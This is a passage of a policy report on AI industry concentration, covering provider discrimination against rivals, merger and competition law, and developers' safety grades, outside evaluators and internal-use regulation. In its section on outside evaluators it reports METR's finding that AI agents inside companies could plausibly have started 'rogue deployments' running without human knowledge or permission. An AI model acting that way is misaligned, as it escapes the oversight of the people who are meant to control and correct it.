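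If α = 0.5, S = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the demand equation gives a margin of 1.67, and the left side is 0.23. With p = 0.275, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the right side is 0.18, so the provider discriminates. If the model's cost parameter is 0.25, the provider gives itself a quality of 0.8 and its rivals 0.6. If rivals could leave twice as easily (η = 1) and shares stayed the same, the quality gap would disappear.

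Most of that gap would exist without sabotage. Even if the provider ignored the customers it could win by making rivals worse, it would give them only about 0.66, because good service earns it more in its own application than from access fees. An authority that found a difference in quality would therefore have trouble telling how much of it was foreclosure.

Besanson assumes a single provider, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to businesses. He expects weaker incentives to discriminate where software lets customers switch easily between providers. He also compares the four main providers, using rough parameters that he calls interpretive. In that comparison, Google and OpenAI appear to have the strongest incentives, while Anthropic has them mainly in coding, where its own tool competes with products built on its model. OpenAI and Anthropic are focused developers. The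 incentive comes from selling both a model and applications that use it, which a company can do without being a diversified conglomerate.

### Merger law in the United States and Europe

American law forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", even between companies in different markets. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled against Procter & Gamble, a soap and detergent maker that had bought the leading bleach brand, Clorox. One reason, according to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, was that the two might one day have competed. Enforcement against such mergers later faded as economists became more doubtful that they caused harm. The 2023 merger guidelines partly revived it by listing mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position, and Ferguson kept those guidelines when he took over the FTC.

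Few cases have tested the revival. The FTC sued in 2023 to stop the drug maker Amgen from buying Horizon Therapeutics, whose products did not compete with Amgen's. The agency feared that Amgen would offer insurers discounts on its popular drugs in return for favouring Horizon's. Amgen settled by promising not to bundle the drugs this way, and the purchase went through.

European authorities have been more willing to object, but the courts have asked for strong evidence. The Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, partly because it expected the merged company to bundle jet engines with aircraft electronics. American authorities had already accepted the deal with conditions. In 2005 a European court found the bundling argument unproven, though it upheld the ban on other grounds. In 2023 the Commission stopped Booking, the hotel site, from buying the flight-booking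 company eTraveli, arguing that flights would bring Booking even more hotel customers.

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026 to replace separate texts on mergers between competitors and other mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). They will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. They include guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival's unfinished product to shut it down, and an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that the Commission considers unproblematic. The Commission has approved over 99 percent of past mergers.

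The April draft put entrenchment on the same level as older theories of harm such as foreclosure, according to Mondaq's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines*. That would make it easier to object to a dominant group's expansion into AI. But the draft also explains when greater scale helps competition. In ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines*, Max von Thun and Claire Lavin argued that its bias towards scale gave large companies more ways to get mergers approved. A group that says it needs to be bigger to build frontier models would be likely to benefit.

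Merger rules don't apply to a company that expands without buying another. European law separately bans dominant companies from abusing their position, and the Commission issued guidelines on that ban in September 2026. The guidelines cover exclusive dealing and refusal to supply, and explain how to assess dominance across an ecosystem of products, according to the European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026). A dominant company can defend its conduct by showing gains that outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

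### The review that SpaceX and Tesla avoided

SpaceX and Tesla ended their talks before any authority had a deal to review. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, had expected that a merger would very likely need European clearance, and Dina (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*, added China. Whether a merger needs European review depends on the companies' sales, not on whether they compete. If the two had agreed terms at the end of December, their merger would probably have been one of the first big cases under the new guidelines.

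A former Justice Department official told Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, that American authorities generally regard such mergers as good for competition because they make supply chains more efficient, but that there was a real risk of a challenge. Sina Finance's Chinese summary of the story, *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026), gives the official's example that other makers of electric or self-driving cars would suffer if only Tesla's cars could use Starlink. It also notes that the outcome would depend on whether Trump's enforcers wanted a fight with Musk, a major Republican donor.

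State officials can bring their own cases. Nathan Johnson, the Democrat elected Texas attorney general in November, promised close scrutiny of any merger between Tesla and SpaceX and warned about concentrated corporate power, according to TMTPost's *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易*. Ehsan (2026), in *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger*, wrote that a 1983 state law could let him slow the deal.

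SpaceX's purchase of xAI was easier because competition law mostly treats combining companies under common control as an internal reorganisation. Its purchase of Cursor needed clearance, but SpaceX was counting Cursor's revenue by the third quarter. An industrial conglomerate thus acquired an AI laboratory, a social network and a coding tool within about eight months without any public challenge.

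### How the Google search judgment treats AI assistants

The American case against Google's search monopoly was not originally about AI. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken the law by paying browser and phone companies to make its search engine the default. By the time he chose remedies in September 2025, ChatGPT had become a serious alternative to Google for many questions, and he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for years.

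The court order in the US search monopoly case against Google covers the Gemini app as well as search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini or require phone makers to carry it as a condition of getting Google's app store. It may still pay for placement, and a Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company was paying Samsung every month to install Gemini on its phones. Default contracts can last no more than a year, so rivals get a regular chance to bid. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI developers. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

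Mehta feared that Google would repeat its methods in a product where it had no monopoly, so he extended the remedy to that product. In October 2025, Britain's competition authority gave Google's search business a special status that allows tailored rules. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but, unlike Mehta's remedy, leaves out the Gemini assistant for now.

### Do the groups starve their rivals or feed them?

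In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading AI companies, although the industry's costs push it towards a few suppliers. Training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the company with the most customers can spread its costs furthest. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one company, for instance if user data or AI-assisted research increases a leader's advantage. They also worry that companies controlling chips, clouds or applications could use them against independent developers.

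The case that groups concentrate capability rests on focused developers having to rent chips from the few groups that own most of them. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models can all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so the variety that customers see may be misleading. The article is a review without measurements of its own, but the point is sound, because a supplier that can decide how fast a developer grows has power over that developer even if it never uses that power.

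The groups' sales to rivals are evidence against foreclosure. Google has sold chips to Anthropic on a very large scale while Anthropic's models have mostly outscored Google's. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX have also sold computing capacity to developers that compete with them. A group that refused would lose the revenue, and the developer could buy from another group. Withholding chips would shut out a rival only if nearly all suppliers did it.

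Stakes in rivals could soften competition, though probably not by much at their present size. Court papers reported by the New York Times in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could not own more than 15 percent. If Gemini takes a customer worth $10 in profit from Claude, Google gains $10 and loses $1.40 through its shares. It also loses whatever it was earning on the chips that served that customer. With a 50 percent stake, Google would lose $5 through its shares and have much less reason to compete.

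In its search case against Google, the US government first asked the court to make the company sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic, an independent developer, competed with Google but needed its money, so it objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger rivals. In March 2025 the government instead asked only that Google give notice of future investments.

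So far, the conglomerates have done more to supply their AI-focused rivals with resources than to withhold them. That could change if chips became much scarcer, or if a conglomerate's own model became clearly better than its rivals' models and earned more from the same chips than those rivals would pay to rent them.

### Comparing remedies

An access duty would require a company that controls chips or models to serve rivals on fair terms. Besanson proposes a version that would require equal service quality, open rules on how assistants choose between services, non-discriminatory terms and published criteria for access to the strongest models. He includes the published criteria because Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. A developer may have good safety reasons for such a restriction, but the criteria would make it harder to use safety as a pretext.

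His own model shows two problems with access duties. Some difference in quality would exist even without any intent to harm, so an authority would need detailed technical records to enforce equal service. A rule that only capped the price of access would also increase the provider's incentive to degrade it, because the provider loses less when low-paying customers leave.

Data separation would stop a cloud company from passing information about its customers to its own AI laboratory. It targets the conduct that the FTC staff documented most clearly and takes nothing from the customers. The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids designated "gatekeepers" to use business customers' non-public data to compete with them, but the Commission named no cloud service in its first designations in 2023. Such a rule can stop the sharing of weekly revenue reports, but it can't do much about an engineer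 who remembers what worked after a year inside the other company.

Limits on defaults affect a conglomerate's ability to distribute AI through its own products. Hardly anyone in the Bing experiment switched when researchers only asked them to choose, so a screen offering a choice of assistants would probably achieve little by itself. Shorter contracts and a ban on exclusivity seem more useful, particularly for assistants, because many people already use more than one. Even with those changes, a start-up would still have to outbid Google for the best position.

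Breaking up a group would remove its reason to favour its own AI. Mehta refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser, a step he considered risky and beyond the scope of Google's offence. After a break-up, however, Google's laboratory would have to buy chips that it now gets at cost, and it would lose the kind of internal funding that protected Korean group firms when credit dried up in 1997. The benefit of a break-up is hard to see when focused developers already hold the top places without one.

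Data separation and limits on exclusive contracts therefore look like better first steps, because they are cheap and reversible. An access duty would make more sense if a group began refusing to sell capacity it used to sell. Undoing a merger is much harder than reversing these measures, which is a reason to examine large mergers closely beforehand, including those between companies that have never competed.

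## Safety records and outside oversight

A group that competes fairly may still be hard to oversee. It can use a new AI model in its own factories, vehicles or networks without selling it to anyone, and a government may be unable to do without the group's other businesses. But a company that already answers to aviation or telecoms regulators has experience of being inspected.

### Safety grades by type of owner

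The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the nine developers answered. Seven outside experts then graded the developers against fixed standards, each in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

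| Developer | Kind of owner | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance | Whistleblowing policy (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Focused | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Focused | 2.28 | C+ | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Digital group | 2.01 | C+ | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | Digital group | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | Focused | 0.88 | F | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Digital group | 0.87 | F | D− | 0.5 |
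| xAI (SpaceX) | Industrial conglomerate | 0.65 | D− | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | Focused | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Focused | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 |

The five focused developers average 1.32 and the four diversified firms 1.21. That difference is much smaller than the range among the focused developers, from 0.33 to 2.66. Focused developers take the top two places among the five American firms, as they did on capability, but with so few firms that could easily be chance. In China, Alibaba and Z.ai have almost the same score.

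The ranking matches capability more closely than ownership. Eight of these developers also appear on Epoch AI's capability index for June 2026, and the first four places are the same on both lists. Perhaps the developers with the strongest models have more dangerous abilities to test for, or more money for safety staff. Regulators and journalists also ask them more questions.

xAI's decline looks at first like evidence against conglomerates. It fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions, and SpaceX bought it in between. But the panel was judging Grok 4.1, which xAI had released before the purchase. xAI had also given up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which commits a company to a public purpose, in 2024. The clearest change after the purchase is that xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began.

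A company loses marks for not answering the survey, because taking part is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The index therefore partly measures openness and agreement with the institute's views. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it can't assess how well they protect their models from theft because they rarely publish this information.

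### What outside evaluators get to see

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

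OpenAI followed in November. Its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than those in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up.

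There is no public sign that Google, Meta or SpaceX has accepted resident evaluators on such terms, but Google and Meta have allowed other outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

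SpaceX did not participate. METR let companies drop out silently, so SpaceX may have declined, withdrawn or never been asked. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies and admitted that its need for good relations with them had affected some of its decisions. The study is good evidence that a digital group can allow this kind of access, but it can't show whether groups or focused developers are safer.

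The Future of Life Institute compared the testing that companies allowed before releasing their models.

| Developer | Outside testers before release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, American and British government institutes | Versions without safety training, for two to three weeks |
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off, for two to three weeks |
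| Meta (Muse Spark) | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Scale AI and Deloitte | Versions without safety training |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | British AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with full reasoning |
| SpaceX (Grok 4.1) | None specified | None specified |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max) | None mentioned publicly | None mentioned publicly |

In the spring, Google and Meta were using more outside testers than Anthropic was. But Meta part-owns Scale AI, one of its testers. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. A large corporate group may find this standard harder to meet, because more potential evaluators already rent its servers or sell it services.

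The focused developers Z.ai and DeepSeek did no better than Alibaba. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and DeepSeek has mentioned none. All three publish models that anyone can download and examine closely, though Alibaba has usually kept its largest ones closed. The index doesn't cover Samsung, SK or LG.

An American agreement may narrow the gap. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. The accord commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The government's AI task force has since met SpaceX, Google,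 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor chosen under the accord could give outsiders their first detailed look at SpaceX's AI work.

### Use inside the group

Most outside testing happens around a model's release, but a company can use a model long before then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work on its latest model only after a period of broad internal use. A focused AI developer mostly uses unreleased models for programming and research. An industrial conglomerate might also use them to plan launches, manage a satellite network or control factory machines, where mistakes could injure people who don't know about the models.

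California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was above that threshold and DeepSeek-V3.2 was far below it. The law's stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. A small laboratory in a high-revenue group therefore faces duties that an equally capable start-up might not.

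Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company places a model on the European market. According to the Act's preamble, these duties do not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

| Duty | On public release | Internal use only |
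|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a report on the model's abilities and intended uses | Yes | No |
| SB 53: publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and it must cover internal use |
| SB 53: send California summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Not a release duty | Yes |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
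| EU: tell the Commission that a model has passed 10²⁵ training operations | Yes | Can fall due before release |
| EU: document the model and, for the largest models, assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes | Only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights |

If SpaceX used an unreleased Grok model to run Starlink for European customers, the EU duties should apply because the model would be essential to a service for others. They probably would not apply if SpaceX used it only to design a rocket valve. SpaceX would still have to give California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an accident that killed three factory workers would fall under workplace-safety law instead.

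SB 53 requires the public report when a developer makes a model available to a "third party", but it doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a sister company under the same control counts. Under European law, supplying a model to a legally separate company for commercial use probably counts as placing it on the market, even if the supplier charges nothing. If so, a merger could reduce oversight. Giving an unreleased Grok model to Tesla's German factory would probably trigger the EU duties today, but the factory's use might count as internal if SpaceX and Tesla merged. No court has tested this.

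Groups also differ in what they promise voluntarily. Meta has said it will send the authorities reports on the risks of using its models internally. Google's framework provides for extra safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, when internal use looks too risky. OpenAI uses another AI model to monitor its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has promised central logs of all critical AI development. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan of this kind from xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. The companies without plans again include all types of owner.

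Staff could warn the authorities, but the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A satellite engineer who saw a model behave dangerously would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and show it unredacted documents.

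### Group accounts and government customers

A laboratory's finances help outsiders judge how much pressure it is under to release its next model, but a conglomerate's accounts can hide them. Alphabet combines the cost of developing its general AI models with other shared costs under "Alphabet-level activities". SpaceX reports an AI segment, but that segment's revenue includes advertising on X and rent from competitors. Anthropic's filing to go public has to describe an AI business and little else. However, focused developers that stay private can disclose even less than a conglomerate does, and none of these accounts shows how much a company spends on safety.

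A government may also hesitate to punish a company it depends on. In 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's federal contracts during a public quarrel. That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA. If officials can't cancel the launches, the threat of losing business gives them little influence over the same company's AI.

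The American government has been tougher on focused developers. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and later restricted an OpenAI model too, according to the Future of Life Institute. These cases fit the idea that breadth protects a company, but a simpler explanation is that Grok was well behind Fable 5, which was among the most capable models in the world, so officials had less reason to restrict it.

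SpaceX, in turn, depends on government for launch licences, radio spectrum and sales, so officials have more ways to put pressure on it than on a company that only sells a chatbot. Whether they would use them probably depends more on politics than on the law.

### Founder control

Because Musk holds a large voting majority at SpaceX, outside shareholders can't make him change how it develops AI. Anthropic's public shareholders will have little more power, but control of the company is divided. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

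Anthropic's trustees could in principle replace directors who neglected safety, while nobody has that power over Musk at SpaceX. But shareholders and founders can amend such arrangements, and the trustees have never had to use their power in a public dispute. OpenAI's experience shows how weak a safety-minded board can be. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

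Founder control is common among digital groups too. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet. In a diversified conglomerate, that control extends across more industries. Elon Musk, for example, decides both when to release Grok and who gets rocket launches and satellite internet.

Joining a corporate group can also make it harder for a laboratory to get a board of its own. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because its leaders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Future of Life Institute still finds it unclear which body inside Google could stop a release without top executives' agreement. It makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, where leaders can overrule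 the safety advisory group.

### The case for established groups

An old, profitable company may be a safer owner than a start-up. It has compliance staff and a reputation to protect, and it can survive without selling its next model.

The whistleblowing scores give the first point some support. Google has no public policy specifically for AI, yet it scored almost as well as Anthropic and got full marks for its investigators' resources. Alibaba scored above zero, unlike Z.ai and DeepSeek, because it filed a general code of ethics when it listed its shares in New York. But policies don't guarantee good conduct. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee and noted complaints of retaliation at DeepMind, though they raised similar concerns about OpenAI.

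Google's caution with chatbots supports the argument about reputation, but that caution lasted only until a competitor released one. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's leaders had told staff that a mistake would damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Three months later, with ChatGPT already popular, Google released a chatbot of its own.

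Penalties can also deter large companies less. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety. That sum is a little over two days of Meta's 2025 profit, but it could close a start-up.

If profits from other businesses make it easier to hold back a dangerous model, Google and Meta should have kept their promises to pause better than Anthropic and OpenAI did. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped those promises, and that some cited what competitors might do. Advertising profits would have let Google and Meta cover the cost of a delay, but did not give either company a reason to let a competitor get ahead.

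Regulated businesses subject a conglomerate to outside inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American rocket launches, proposed fines of about $633,000 against SpaceX in 2024 for breaking the terms of its licences, and Musk threatened to sue. The agency's inspectors look at whether a launch endangers the public, but they have neither the mandate nor the expertise to check whether an AI model used to plan the launch misled the engineers.
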